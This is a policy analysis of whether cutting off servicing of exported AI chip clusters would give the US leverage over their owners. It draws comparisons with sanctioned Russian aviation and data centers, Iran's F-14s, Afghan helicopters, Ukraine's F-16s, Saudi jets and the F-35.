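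Some Russian telecom companies also stockpiled, spending tens of millions of dollars on Cisco, Nokia and Ericsson equipment after the war began, according to DGAP, a German foreign policy institute. It expected the reserves to last until the end of 2024 at most. Economists cited in Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian IT Sector Effectively Serves the Kremlin Despite Sanctions* think that unofficial imports have kept telecom services running but discouraged investment. The same article reports that 10–13% of highly qualified IT specialists have left Russia. Their skills are harder to buy through traders in third countries than equipment is.

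More serious trouble came about three and a half years after the vendors left. Accidents at small Russian data centers rose sharply from the second half of 2025, according to www1.ru (2026). *Data centers in Russia are failing en masse*, from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, puts the share of commercial data centers affected at about 20%. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in reporting such failures, but its account of the cause matches the Russian one. The failing equipment is mostly backup batteries, diesel generators and cooling systems that are 10–15 years old. Poor stocks, difficult imports and earlier cuts to maintenance spending made the problem worse.

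We can learn little about GPUs from this wave of accidents, and a new campus in Abu Dhabi won't have 15-year-old generators for a long time. The difference between large and small operators is more relevant. Two of the largest, RTK-TsOD and the state-controlled bank Sber, say they have found substitutes and maintain their equipment as usual. They would probably say this even if it weren't true, but they have the money to buy early and employ their own engineers. G42 and Humain are more like Sber than like a small local data center.

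### Gaps in the evidence

Outsiders don't know how much of the time unsupported clusters work. Owners of smuggled GPUs have good reason to keep quiet, and the filings and network scans that expose them show only that the chips exist or are switched on. We are also more likely to hear about clusters that kept running. A company that bought 500 smuggled H100s and gave up after a year of faults wouldn't appear in a loan document, and it might have sold its GPUs to someone better at running them.

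The Chinese repair trade may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. It grew out of an existing business in gaming GPUs, in a city full of electronics workshops, and it serves a stock of hundreds of thousands of chips. A repair firm in Dubai or Kuala Lumpur would start with fewer technicians and donor boards. It would also have more to fear from US penalties if it needed American parts for its other customers.

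Russia's experience of managing without vendors comes mainly from ordinary servers, telecom equipment and gaming cards, where faults are much less disruptive than in a large training job. It therefore supports the view that a cut-off recipient could keep offering basic computing services, but it is much weaker evidence that the recipient could train very large models on GB300 racks.

### Which substitutes each recipient could use

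| Substitute | G42 or Humain | Holder of smuggled chips in China | Cloud company in Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled spares | Strong if bought before the cut-off | Expensive at gray-market prices | Limited by cash |
| Cannibalized units | Strong, with hundreds of identical racks | Weak for small, mixed fleets | Fair for larger operators |
| Gray-market parts | Available, but a political risk | Already the usual source | Probably available through regional traders |
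| Local engineers | Affordable, but few know Blackwell | Strong for H100s, unclear for racks | Mixed |
| Chinese chips | Would endanger American tenants and future orders | Already available | Plausible for Chinese customers |

The simplest way for a rich buyer to replace the vendor's supply of spares is to stockpile GPUs. At a 4% annual failure rate, a recipient with 35,000 GPUs would need about 4,200 spares to replace every failure for three years, or 12% of its original purchase. It could use the extra GPUs in the meantime and strip them for parts later. G42 can buy that many without asking BIS while its special approval lasts, but BIS would know in advance if Humain was building a stockpile and could limit it.

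Repair capacity wouldn't have to be large either. The same recipient would have about 117 failed GPUs a month, less than a quarter of what the larger Shenzhen firm says it can handle. At that firm's H100 prices, repairing all of them would cost $2–4 million a year. GB300 repairs would surely cost more, but even several times that amount would be small for a state-backed company with a billion-dollar cluster. Finding people who can do the work would be harder. Sending the GPUs to Shenzhen would be an export to China that needs a US license, and doing so without one would give Washington another violation to punish.

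Holders of smuggled chips vary a great deal in how well they can manage without the vendor. DeepSeek has its own engineers and thousands of GPUs. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese universities and research institutes that together bought just 56 restricted chips over about six months, through companies without credentials. An institute with eight GPUs can't strip one server for parts to repair the others, so it depends on outside repairers.

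Chinese chips can't be used to repair an Nvidia cluster, because they don't fit its servers and need different software, but a buyer could choose them instead of Nvidia's for its next purchase. The Decoder notes earlier reports that DeepSeek struggled with the performance of Huawei's chips, so switching is difficult even for a capable company. G42 would lose more by switching, since its tenants OpenAI and Microsoft are unlikely to run their models on Huawei hardware. But if a cut-off had already driven those tenants away, G42 would have less reason to avoid switching.

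Cloud companies in Southeast Asia fall in between, and one of them may soon provide better evidence. In late November 2026 Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its Malaysian subsidiaries over concerns that chips could reach unauthorized users, TechSpot reports. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. If the blacklisting stops suppliers from sending parts, as an Entity List designation normally would, Megaspeed will have to maintain those GPUs by other means. At a 4% annual failure rate, it would have to repair or replace nearly 290 a month, more than the smaller Shenzhen firm could handle.

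## Compare with civil aircraft under sanctions

Boeing and Airbus stopped servicing Russia's airliners in early 2022, yet about four-fifths of the aircraft at its largest airlines were still flying in the summer of 2026. Russia kept them going with smuggled parts, parts stripped from other aircraft, and looser safety standards, and it did not end its war in Ukraine. Washington got more by offering to restore service. In 2025 it let Belarus's state airline buy parts again, and Belarus freed 52 political prisoners. In most respects a cut-off should hurt an airline more than the owner of an AI cluster, so Russia's experience is discouraging for anyone who wants to rely on servicing as leverage.

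### Why an airliner needs its maker

Some engine parts have a fixed life. An airline has to replace a turbine disk, for instance, after a number of flights set by the maker, even if the disk looks sound, because an engine casing can't contain one that bursts. Engines also need overhauls in specialized shops, which use the maker's manuals, tools and parts. The US government exploited this dependence in 2025, when it suspended engine exports for China's C919 airliner. The rest of the aircraft goes through a "C check" every 1.5–2 years and a more thorough "D check" every 6–12 years, according to the Odessa Journal.

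An airliner needs legal approval as well as parts. A national regulator certifies it as airworthy only if the airline follows the maker's maintenance instructions and can document where the important parts came from. Without a valid certificate, an aircraft can't normally enter other countries. AVweb's *Commerce Department Sanctions Maintenance On Russian Planes* reports that Bermuda and Ireland, which had registered many of the jets that Russian airlines leased, withdrew those jets' certificates soon after Russia invaded Ukraine.

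### How much of the Russian fleet kept flying

Russia had 1,290 civil aircraft in use in late February 2022, according to Carnegie Politika. About 900 of them (70%) were foreign-built, and these carried 95% of the traffic. Airbus announced after Boeing that it had suspended support and spare parts, according to The Reporters' Collective's *Indian Traders Saw a War and Cashed In*. The main Western engine makers also withdrew. Leasing companies impounded 77 jets abroad, and Russia re-registered most of the others so that its airlines could keep using them. The government still treats this arrangement as temporary, though Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026) reports a plan to extend it to the end of 2028.

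No source seems to have counted Russia's commercial fleet the same way every year. Stewart, Sargent and Franzoni's *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia's Commercial Aviation* found that the fleet in service shrank by 17% during 2022. Russia's aviation regulator, Rosaviatsia, said that airlines withdrew another 58 aircraft in 2024, leaving 1,138. Air Data News' *Russia turns to grounded Boeing 747s and other aging aircraft* put the fleet at 1,135 by October 2025, of which 1,088 were active and about 67% were foreign-built.

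These figures allow a rough estimate of how fast the foreign-built fleet wore out:

- February 2022, after the 77 seizures: 0.70 × 1,290 − 77 ≈ 826
- October 2025: 0.67 × 1,135 ≈ 760

That is a fall of 8% in just over three and a half years, or roughly 2% a year. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of aircraft, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. Still, Russia apparently lost more foreign-built jets to seizure abroad at the start of the war than to wear and missing parts over the following years.

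However, a registered aircraft may not be flying. In summer 2026, the newspaper Kommersant counted 130 of 673 aircraft out of service at Russia's 11 largest airlines, according to Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026). That is 19.3%, about twice the normal rate. The state-controlled Aeroflot group was close to normal, at roughly 10%, while the other airlines together had 29% grounded. Experts told Kommersant that even having a third of aircraft grounded was "not a bad result" after nearly five years of sanctions.

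Airlines with newer Western aircraft have done worst, according to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026). Pobeda, Aeroflot's budget airline, had all 42 of its Boeing 737s flying in summer 2026, while S7, the largest private carrier, had 33 of its 104 aircraft out of service, mostly because of engine problems. Many of S7's jets belong to the Airbus A320neo family, whose Pratt & Whitney engines have a manufacturing defect that requires early removal and inspection. In January 2025, 31 of S7's 39 A320neo-family jets were idle (The Moscow Times, 2025).

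Airlines elsewhere had to remove the same engines, so sanctions didn't cause all of S7's losses. But S7 couldn't send its engines back to the maker. It planned to ration its remaining flying hours so that most of the jets could return for the busy season, according to www1.ru's *В России перестал летать каждый второй Airbus neo* (2024). The owner of a cut-off cluster would be in much the same position if its GB300 racks turned out to have widespread defects like those on Titan.

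### Parts from third countries

Russian airlines imported at least $1.2 billion worth of parts between May 2022 and June 2023, according to a Reuters analysis of customs records, published in Cyprus Mail (2023). In November 2022, for example, a Ural Airlines A320 was already grounded when a navigation component made by the American company Northrop Grumman arrived. The aircraft was back in service a week later.

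The Moscow Times' *Russia Has Imported 1Bln Euros in Sanctioned Aircraft Parts Since 2022* (2025) reports that the Finnish broadcaster Yle found a similar sum, at least €1 billion, over a longer period. The two counts may have included different parts. Yle traced around 4,000 shipments up to September 2024 and more than 360 companies, according to Air Data News. About a third of the exports came from the UAE, so a chip buyer in Abu Dhabi that was cut off would already have traders nearby with experience in trading sanctioned parts.

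The trade took a few months to start. In March 2022 a Russian official said that Chinese suppliers were refusing to sell parts for fear of sanctions, but by June China's ambassador said they were ready to supply them (Fortune, 2022). Middlemen don't always charge much for the risk. In one alleged scheme to send a $500,000 flight display through India, they received a 12% commission, according to BlackSeaNews' *Russia's Circumvention of Sanctions to Sustain Civil Aviation in 2025*.

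Russian airlines also strip some aircraft to repair others, though nobody has published a reliable total. RBC-Ukraine describes a deal worth about $130 million in which Aeroflot obtained cargo aircraft from another Russian company solely to dismantle them. Ukraine's military intelligence says Russia is taking apart even new aircraft and making some parts by hand from unsuitable materials, according to Euromaidan Press. Ukraine has an interest in describing the fleet as near collapse. RBC-Ukraine also relayed an intelligence estimate that the fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026, which didn't happen.

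Russia has struggled to replace its Western jets. RFE/RL's *Russia Dusts Off Ukrainian-Designed, Soviet-Era Passenger Jets As Sanctions Bite* reports that Russia planned to build 127 airliners from 2023 to 2025 but had delivered only 13 by January 2026. It has since asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance. According to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026), Vietnamese airlines would risk US sanctions if they agreed, because they would be supplying Airbus or Boeing jets.

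### Denial orders and foreign repair shops

BIS tried to stop foreign companies from servicing the aircraft. It published a list of jets that had flown to Russia without permission and warned that General Prohibition Ten covered refueling, repairs and spare parts for them. The list reached 183 aircraft in August 2022, including some built outside the US, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). BIS also issued temporary denial orders against Aeroflot, Ural and other airlines.

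These orders haven't stopped the aircraft from flying abroad. In April 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its first order against Aeroflot partly on a Boeing 777's flight from Dubai to Moscow. It later recorded the same aircraft arriving from Istanbul, Delhi, Bangkok and Shanghai. In August 2025 the jet flew to Antalya and the Maldives and returned from Phuket, according to BIS's *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* (2025). BIS has also recorded one of Ural's A320s flying to and from Central Asia every year since 2022. It has continued to renew the orders because the airlines are still violating them.

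Turkey shows how foreign service companies react to US warnings. BIS sent warning letters to firms in the Turkish aviation industry, according to ch-aviation. Havas, the largest ground handler, and one of its main competitors then stopped serving Western-built jets flown by Russian airlines, but smaller firms continued, as Soylu reported for Middle East Eye. Russian and Belarusian airlines had flown Boeings to Turkey more than 2,100 times in the four months to January 2023. Turkey then banned airports from refueling these aircraft, according to bne IntelliNews' *Turkey bans airports from refuelling Boeings operated by Russian airlines*. Aeroflot's Boeings were still flying to Antalya in 2025, so they must have refueled there or carried enough fuel for the return trip.

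Companies with a lot of American business therefore seem to give up work in response to a denial order, but small firms may take it over. Russia has also used repair shops that Washington has little power to threaten. RFE/RL reports that Aeroflot has sent Airbus jets to Tehran for maintenance.

### The cost in safety

Equipment malfunctions have risen much faster than the fleet has shrunk. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) reported that aviation incidents doubled in 2023 even though there were fewer flights. Citing a Russian monitoring channel, The Moscow Times (2025) reported a fourfold increase in malfunctions in 2025 compared with the same period of 2024, when the channel recorded just over 200. The channel might have become better at finding them. Either way, the registered fleet hardly changed in size between those two years, so most of the affected aircraft presumably flew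 again. Malfunction counts therefore overstate permanent losses, much as interruption counts do on an AI cluster.

Russian regulators tolerate a lot, but they still ground some aircraft. In 2026 Rosaviatsia grounded three of the nine aircraft at Azur Air, the largest charter airline, after inspections inside their engines, according to Charter 97's *Russia's Largest Charter Airline Has A Third Of Its Fleet Out* (2026). UNITED24 Media reports that Ural Airlines announced a plan to keep A320s flying beyond 96,000 hours using its own maintenance center, which Airbus hasn't certified.

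Rosaviatsia's worst case is a gradual decline. Its head warned in October 2025 that Russia could lose 109 foreign-made planes over five years, about 14% of the total, or 3% a year.

### Iran's decades without normal support

The US has restricted aircraft and parts for Iran for most of the time since the 1979 revolution. Iran has kept old airliners and its American F-14 fighters in service by smuggling parts, stripping them from other aircraft, and training its own mechanics. RFE/RL reports that one of Iran's Boeing 747s is nearly 50 years old. This has left Iran with a poor accident record and many idle aircraft. Still, its airlines have survived far longer than an AI chip stays useful, and its repair shops are now good enough to sell help to Russia.

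Iran did make one large concession in a deal that involved aircraft. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, it accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief that included new airliners, parts and servicing. Oil sales and access to banks were worth much more to Iran, so aircraft probably had only a small influence on its decision. Iran Air had received three new Airbus jets by the time the US left the agreement in 2018.

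Neither Iran nor Russia appears to have changed its main policies because its airliners were hard to maintain. The comparison with AI chips is imperfect, because giving up a war is a far bigger concession for a government than giving up a Chinese cloud customer. Besides forcing a change of policy, the controls on Russia were partly meant to "atrophy key sectors" of its industry, as BIS wrote in the Aeroflot order, and to some extent they have.

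### What the US got for servicing Belavia

The US offered to let Belavia, the Belarusian state airline, get its aircraft serviced again after BIS put it under a denial order in 2022. On September 11, 2025, a US envoy in Minsk announced sanctions relief for the airline, and President Alexander Lukashenko released 52 political prisoners. The State Department called the relief "limited," according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Says Sanctions Waiver for Belarusian Airline Is Limited* (2025). It allowed Belavia to service its existing fleet and buy components for it.

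The US got a one-time release of prisoners and no broader change. More than 1,100 people remained in prison for opposing the government, and activists added nine more to the list of political prisoners the next day, according to *The Belarusian regime releases 52 political prisoners* (2025) by OSW, a Polish research institute. OSW also warned that some of the aircraft parts could end up in Russia. Belarus later freed more prisoners in exchange for other kinds of sanctions relief. It freed 123 in December 2025 in return for the US lifting sanctions on potash, a fertilizer, and 250 in March 2026 after the US agreed to drop sanctions on several companies, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Belarus frees a further 250 political prisoners* (2026).

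BIS attached a condition to Belavia's relief that, like the conditions on AI chips, restricted how the airline could use equipment it already had. Eight Boeing 737s could receive repairs and fly to most countries, but not to Russia. ch-aviation reported that flight-tracking data soon showed five of the eight flying there. Charter 97's *Belavia Violates Conditions For Lifting U.S. Sanctions* (2025) reports that investigative journalists later put the number at seven between September and November.

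BIS responded by loosening the condition, and Belavia kept its access to parts despite having openly broken it. BIS reissued the authorization on October 10 and November 3 to change which aircraft and destinations it covered (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Statement of Licensing Policy for Export, Reexport, and Transfer (In-Country) Applications*, 2025). The November version no longer listed Russia among the forbidden destinations, and it added a ninth Boeing, which Belavia operates for the Belarusian government (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS didn't explain why. It may have been making a further concession in the talks, or have decided that the ban was impractical for an airline whose country's main neighbor is Russia.

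BIS kept some control. Suppliers can send ordinary parts for these aircraft to repair shops in most other countries, but they need an export license to ship them to Belarus itself. BIS can also revoke the whole authorization at any time.

### Airliners and clusters compared

The last column of the table gives the effect of each difference on servicing leverage over a cluster, compared with leverage over an airline.

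| Feature | Airliner | AI cluster | Leverage over the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | One worn part can keep the aircraft on the ground | Other GPUs keep working | Weaker |
| Fixed expiry | Key engine parts have a legal limit | None, apart from some software licenses | Weaker |
| Location | Lands abroad, where owners can seize it and airports can refuse service | Stays in the recipient's building | Weaker |
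| Size of parts | An engine weighs tons | A GPU module fits in a suitcase | Weaker |
| Traceability | A part without records may be unusable | A GPU without records works as usual | Weaker |
| Makers | Many part makers and repair shops | Nvidia alone controls the GPU design and signed firmware | Stronger |
| Customers | Domestic passengers have few alternatives | Foreign tenants can move elsewhere | Stronger |
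| Danger to the public | A missing part can kill passengers | Failures rarely endanger anyone | Stronger, because a cut-off is easier to justify |
| Loss of value | Useful for decades | Outdated within a few years | Weaker for a cut-off, stronger for denial of new chips |

AI chips become outdated faster than aircraft, so their owners depend more on new purchases and less on a long-term supply of parts. A 20-year-old 737 carries as many passengers as it did when it was new, so an airline under sanctions can go a long time without new aircraft, but it has to keep finding parts for the old ones. A cluster owner needs new chips every few years to keep up with competitors, and only has to keep the old ones running until then. A stockpile of spare GPUs can cover those few years, while no airline could store enough engines for the next 20 years.

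The best argument that chips could give more leverage than aircraft is that so few companies make chips. A Russian workshop can make an aircraft bracket or seal, perhaps badly, but no workshop can make a Blackwell GPU or sign its firmware. An owner without spares would therefore have to buy genuine Nvidia parts or salvage them.

It wouldn't need many, though. A 35,000-GPU cluster might lose about 1,400 GPUs in a year. B300 servers sell on China's gray market for about $125,000 per GPU, and at that price replacing the lost GPUs would cost $175 million, about a sixth of what Russian airlines were spending on imported parts. The modules for a GB300 rack are different and might be harder to find. But Yle's figures imply about 1,500 shipments of aircraft parts to Russia a year, and a single shipment could hold dozens of GPUs.

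Aircraft are also much easier to monitor than AI chips. Anyone with a flight-tracking account could see Belavia's jets landing in Moscow, and BIS used the same kind of public data against Aeroflot. If G42 rented GPUs to a forbidden customer, the data center would look the same from outside.

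## Compare with the upkeep of exported weapons

Military aircraft usually depend on their suppliers even more than airliners do, but cutting off their support has had uneven results. The share of Afghanistan's Black Hawk helicopters that were ready to fly halved in June 2021 as American contractors left, while Iran kept some of its F-14 fighters going for 47 years. Ukraine made a concession a week after Washington suspended military aid in March 2025, but Iran never gave in. When the US objected to Saudi Arabia's bombing of Yemen, it didn't try withdrawing maintenance.

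### How suppliers keep a hold after delivery

An exporter's simplest leverage is its control over parts. Some military components have only one maker, and the buyer may not be allowed to open them. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* notes that many of the F-35's electronic boxes are sealed for export control reasons, so buyers have to send them to designated facilities for repair.

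The supplier may also provide the mechanics. RANE's *Gulf Cooperation Council Members Continue to Build Air Force Capabilities* (2014) describes Saudi Arabia as particularly dependent on foreign contractors and on depot maintenance, the heavy overhauls that an airbase can't do. Data gives the supplier a third source of leverage. Combat aircraft carry files describing enemy radars and missiles, and these files go out of date when the enemy changes its equipment.

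Finally, the US checks on sensitive weapons after delivery to confirm that the buyer still has them and is using them as agreed. This end-use monitoring takes nothing away from the buyer, but it can reveal a violation. It is hard to do well. In 2020, SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghanistan, found that the Defense Department wasn't meeting its own monitoring requirements there (SIGAR, *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed*, 2023). The US still had thousands of troops in the country at the time, giving it far more access than BIS will ever have to a data center in Abu Dhabi.

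### Iran's F-14s

Iran received 79 F-14s in the 1970s, with a maintenance package and ten years of spare parts, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). American technicians left after the 1979 revolution, and sanctions cut off new parts after Iranian students seized the US embassy that November. Air & Space Magazine's *Persian Cats* reports that 27 of Iran's own F-14 pilots also left the country in 1979 and quotes a former pilot as saying that many Iranian technicians did too.

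In May 1980 the CIA predicted that few, if any, of Iran's F-14s would be airworthy after the end of the year (CIA's *Iran* (1980)). But Iran flew them throughout the eight-year war that began when Iraq invaded that September. The table uses figures from CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984), though those for 1980 rest on assumed readiness rates.

| Fighter | Operational, September 1980 | Operational, July 1984 |
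|---|---|---|
| F-14 | 30 of 76 (39%) | 15 of 70 (21%) |
| F-4 | 98 of 195 (50%) | 35 of 80 (44%) |
| F-5 | 105 of 175 (60%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |

The number of operational F-14s in Iran halved in a little under four years during a major war, a decline of roughly 17% a year. Other estimates are more favorable to Iran. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute told NPR that Iran kept 20 to 30 operational during the war.

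The CIA said F-14 parts were almost impossible to buy because only the United States made them. Tires and seats were easy to find, and some electronics were available at inflated prices. Missing parts were only one of the problems. Readiness fell further for the F-5 than for the F-14, even though the CIA had thought in 1980 that the F-5's parts shortages were less severe than the F-4's. Political purges and sabotage by disaffected ground crews also did damage.

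Besides smuggling and reusing parts, Iran hired about 120 foreign technicians to do or supervise the hardest maintenance. The CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984) found from satellite images that the number of operational fighters and transports had risen slightly in late 1983. CIA analysts weren't sure why, but thought Iran might have become better at reusing parts or might be flying aircraft with some systems broken. The number of flyable aircraft doesn't reflect the loss of the F-14's main weapon, the Phoenix missile. Iran fired nearly all its Phoenixes during the war, and many of the rest didn't work.

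The US shredded its own retired F-14s to keep their parts from reaching Iran. The aviation historian Tom Cooper thinks Iran still had about ten working F-14s in early 2026. Israeli airstrikes that March probably destroyed most or all of them, according to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*, although Cooper says some of the targets were wooden decoys.

None of this made Iran's government more cooperative, but the government did respond to offers of supplies, much as Belarus did when the US offered to let its airline buy parts again. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran missiles and spare parts to try to free Americans held by Iran's allies in Lebanon. The kidnappers released three hostages and then took three more.

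### Afghanistan's helicopters

Capability fell much faster in Afghanistan, where American-funded contractors did most of the maintenance. The number of contracted mechanics working on the air force's aircraft, excluding the Russian-made Mi-17 helicopter, fell from 409 in April 2021 to 101 in June, according to SIGAR (2021). Black Hawk readiness fell from 77% in April and May to 39% in June. A former Afghan general, Sami Sadat, later told SIGAR that 60% of the Black Hawks were grounded within months.

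Afghans couldn't take over the work because they had filled none of the Black Hawk mechanic posts at the two higher certification levels. The US had moved the Afghan air force from the Mi-17, which its mechanics knew well, to the more complex Black Hawk. The switch pushed back when the air force might maintain its own helicopters from 2019 to at least 2030. In June 2021 it still had several times as many qualified Mi-17 mechanics as it needed, and the Mi-17 fleet met its readiness target.

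The contractors' departure doesn't fully explain the fall in readiness. Readiness of the AC-208, a light attack plane, fell from 93% to 63% in June even though it had enough qualified Afghan mechanics. The Taliban were advancing across the country, and every type of aircraft was flying at least 25% past its recommended maintenance intervals. SIGAR attributes the fall to both the offensive and the withdrawal.

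American advisers had predicted in January that no type of aircraft would stay effective for more than a few months without contractors. As the contractors withdrew, Afghan crews took responsibility for more equipment and attended more classes, which delayed the decline. The government fell in August, so nobody knows how much of the contractors' work the crews could have taken over.

The US tried to continue helping by video. John Sopko, who headed SIGAR, doubted this would be enough and told reporters that "you've got to be there sometimes," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog*. The Afghans also lost track of their stores. Contractors had run the inventory software, and senior Afghan officials told SIGAR that their staff had almost no way to see its data after the contractors left. A cluster owner could have the same problem if its integrator kept the only record of spare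 parts and firmware versions, but could easily avoid it by keeping a copy.

This case shows how quickly a buyer can lose the use of its weapons, but it offers little evidence about whether threats to withdraw upkeep work. The US withdrew the contractors because its 2020 agreement with the Taliban required it to, and it wasn't asking the Afghan government to do anything in return for keeping them. Still, the Afghan government's total dependence hadn't made it heed American warnings. Several former officials told SIGAR that Afghan elites ignored signs from three US administrations that a withdrawal was coming because they thought their country was too important to abandon.

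### Jamming support for Ukraine's F-16s

Ukraine's F-16s carry American AN/ALQ-131 pods, which send out radio signals to confuse Russian radars. The Russians respond by changing frequencies, so the pods need constant reprogramming (Euromaidan Press, *Will Trump stop Ukraine’s F-16s from jamming Russian radars?*). When Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway gave Ukraine the jets, a US Air Force squadron reprogrammed their electronic warfare systems, according to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters.

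On March 4, 2025, President Trump suspended all military aid to Ukraine after a public quarrel with President Zelensky. Forbes reported a few days later that the US had also stopped supporting the jamming equipment on Ukraine's F-16s (RBC-Ukraine's *US partially stops support for F-16 fighters in Ukraine* (2025)). The jamming pods would keep working with their last programming but might soon become obsolete, according to Ukrainian News' *US limits support for F-16 fighters transferred to Ukrainian army*. SOFX's *Europe urged to reconsider F-35 purchase from US over kill switch fears* relayed reports that the F-16s had stopped functioning, but Forbes had written that the US couldn't simply turn them off.

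Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much protection the jets lost. The loss would have depended mainly on how quickly the Russians changed their radars. The risk to an unpatched AI cluster likewise depends on its attackers. Ukraine also had partial substitutes, because it could eventually fit jamming equipment made elsewhere and its French Mirage jets already carried their own.

Ukraine did change its position on March 11, when it accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the US resumed military aid and intelligence sharing. But jamming support was a small part of what Ukraine had lost. It was fighting a war with American weapons and intelligence, and losing them could get people killed within days. Ukraine also gave up fairly little by accepting, because the ceasefire needed Russia's agreement too, and Russia didn't give it.

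The US resumed support for Ukraine's F-16s. On May 2 the State Department approved a possible sale of training and sustainment for the jets, worth an estimated $310.5 million (Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Ukraine* (2025)). The services included repairs and software upgrades (Bloomberg Government's *US Approves Up to $350 Million in Ukraine F-16 Training, Support* (2025)).

### Saudi Arabia's air campaign in Yemen

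Saudi Arabia is closer to a Gulf chip buyer, because it is a rich partner that Washington wanted to restrain without losing it. It began bombing Yemen in 2015 with an air force that relied on American and British companies. Britain had supplied around half of its military jets under contracts that also covered maintenance and components, according to IPPR's *UK ties with Saudi Arabia*. CAAT, which campaigns against the arms trade, calls support from the British company BAE Systems "absolutely essential" to the Saudi war effort.

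The two governments could therefore probably have grounded much of the Saudi air force by withdrawing maintenance. The US instead restricted some arms sales and military support. In December 2016 the Obama administration blocked a sale of guided bomb kits over civilian deaths, and the Trump administration reversed this the next year. In November 2018 the US stopped refueling the coalition's aircraft in flight. In February 2021 President Biden ended support for "offensive operations" and related arms sales, but American companies continued to maintain Saudi aircraft. The US lifted its ban on selling offensive weapons in 2024.

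Security Force Monitor's *Methodology connecting US sales to the Saudi Emirati coalition* (2022), written for a joint investigation with the Washington Post, identified 39 air force units in the coalition that could have carried out airstrikes in Yemen. Over seven years of war, the US approved 213 contracts that probably benefited 38 of those units.

The bombing continued for years and largely stopped only with a truce in April 2022, 14 months after Biden's announcement. Military stalemate and Houthi attacks on its oil facilities had also given Saudi Arabia reasons to want a truce, so it is hard to give the American limits much credit for it.

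Withdrawing maintenance was difficult partly because the same jets defended Saudi cities against missiles and drones, and a repaired F-15 can fly both offensive and defensive missions. The US would have a similar problem with a cluster that ran OpenAI's models in some racks and a forbidden customer's models in others, particularly if the recipient could move customers between racks.

The US has also been reluctant to disturb the relationship that makes servicing possible. According to the Washington Institute, the US military mission that processes Saudi arms purchases has never left Saudi Arabia during a crisis. Saudi Arabia is buying from more suppliers and producing more of its own arms, which should reduce US leverage over time. AGSI's *Saudi Defense Sector Makes Strides in Air Power* attributes these changes to aerial threats and economic plans rather than American pressure.

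### The F-35 and the "kill switch"

The F-35 is the closest weapons parallel to AI chips because so much of its value depends on American software. Its logistics system, ALIS, tracks the condition of each aircraft, directs spare parts and technicians to where they will be needed, and provides technical data and training. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) calls ALIS one of the program's most troubled systems. A cloud-based system, ODIN, is gradually replacing it.

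Crews also use ALIS or ODIN to load mission data files before a flight. The files describe the radars and other threats the aircraft may meet, so that it can identify them and plan the route with the least risk of detection. Facilities in the United States prepare the files, and partner countries pay for the work. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the files, but the US definitively refused in 2009, according to an analyst quoted by TWZ.

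European worries about this dependence grew in March 2025, after the US suspended aid to Ukraine. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defense company, suggested that the US could ground Germany's future F-35s through the mission planning system. Belgium's defense chief replied that there was "no indication" that a remote shutdown was possible. The Swiss defense ministry said nobody could remotely control or block the aircraft, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use them in its own defense. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, pointed journalists to both statements. On March 18 the Pentagon's F-35 office said "There is no kill switch" (Lockheed Martin, *There Is No Kill Switch*). According to Breaking Defense (2025), the office was trying to reassure partners after two American allies said publicly that they were reconsidering their fighter plans.

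All of them had a reason to be reassuring, as Nvidia did when it issued its own "no kill switch" statement. Their denials are probably true, but they cover only remote disabling. Losing updates is a separate risk, and the Swiss ministry acknowledged that complete independence from foreign manufacturers wasn't realistic. An analyst at RUSI, a British defense think tank, said that many F-35 customers depend on the mission data files (RUSI's *Will Lockheed’s F-35 become a casualty of Donald Trump?* (2025)).

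TWZ argues that an F-35 fleet without American support would "quickly start to become unusable." This prediction is untested because the US has never cut off an F-35 operator, and the CIA's forecast for the F-14 is a reason for some caution. But the F-35 has little reliability to lose. *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that only 25% of the fleet could perform all its missions in fiscal 2025, even with the manufacturer's full support.

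Israel protected itself in advance by negotiating the right to operate its F-35s outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs parts from abroad. A chip buyer with enough bargaining power could similarly ask for spare GPUs, long-lasting software licenses and repair training before it signs.

In Turkey's case, the US withheld the aircraft themselves, which was equivalent to denying new chips. It expelled Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019 for buying Russian S-400 air defense missiles, and blocked delivery of F-35s that Turkey had already paid for. Despite this severe penalty, Turkey kept the missiles and kept developing its own stealth fighter.

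Most European buyers have accepted the dependence. In September 2026, China Military Online's *Purchases of US-made fighter jets highlight Europe's defense autonomy dilemma* reported that several countries were putting new American jets into service while the US kept control of the F-35's source code and mission systems. A Chinese military outlet has an interest in making that point, but TWZ's account of the software is much the same. The British analyst Justin Bronk has suggested that buyers accept this partly because a country that also relies on the US for targeting, satellite communications and munitions would have bigger problems than its F-35 data if relations broke down.

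A supplier can restrict some military equipment remotely. According to *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026), Ukrainian forces reported in October 2026 that their Starshield satellite terminals had stopped working properly above about 160 km/h, which disrupted fast drones. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the terminals, said that the US military and ultimately the president decided any limits. Reports differed on who had ordered this limit.

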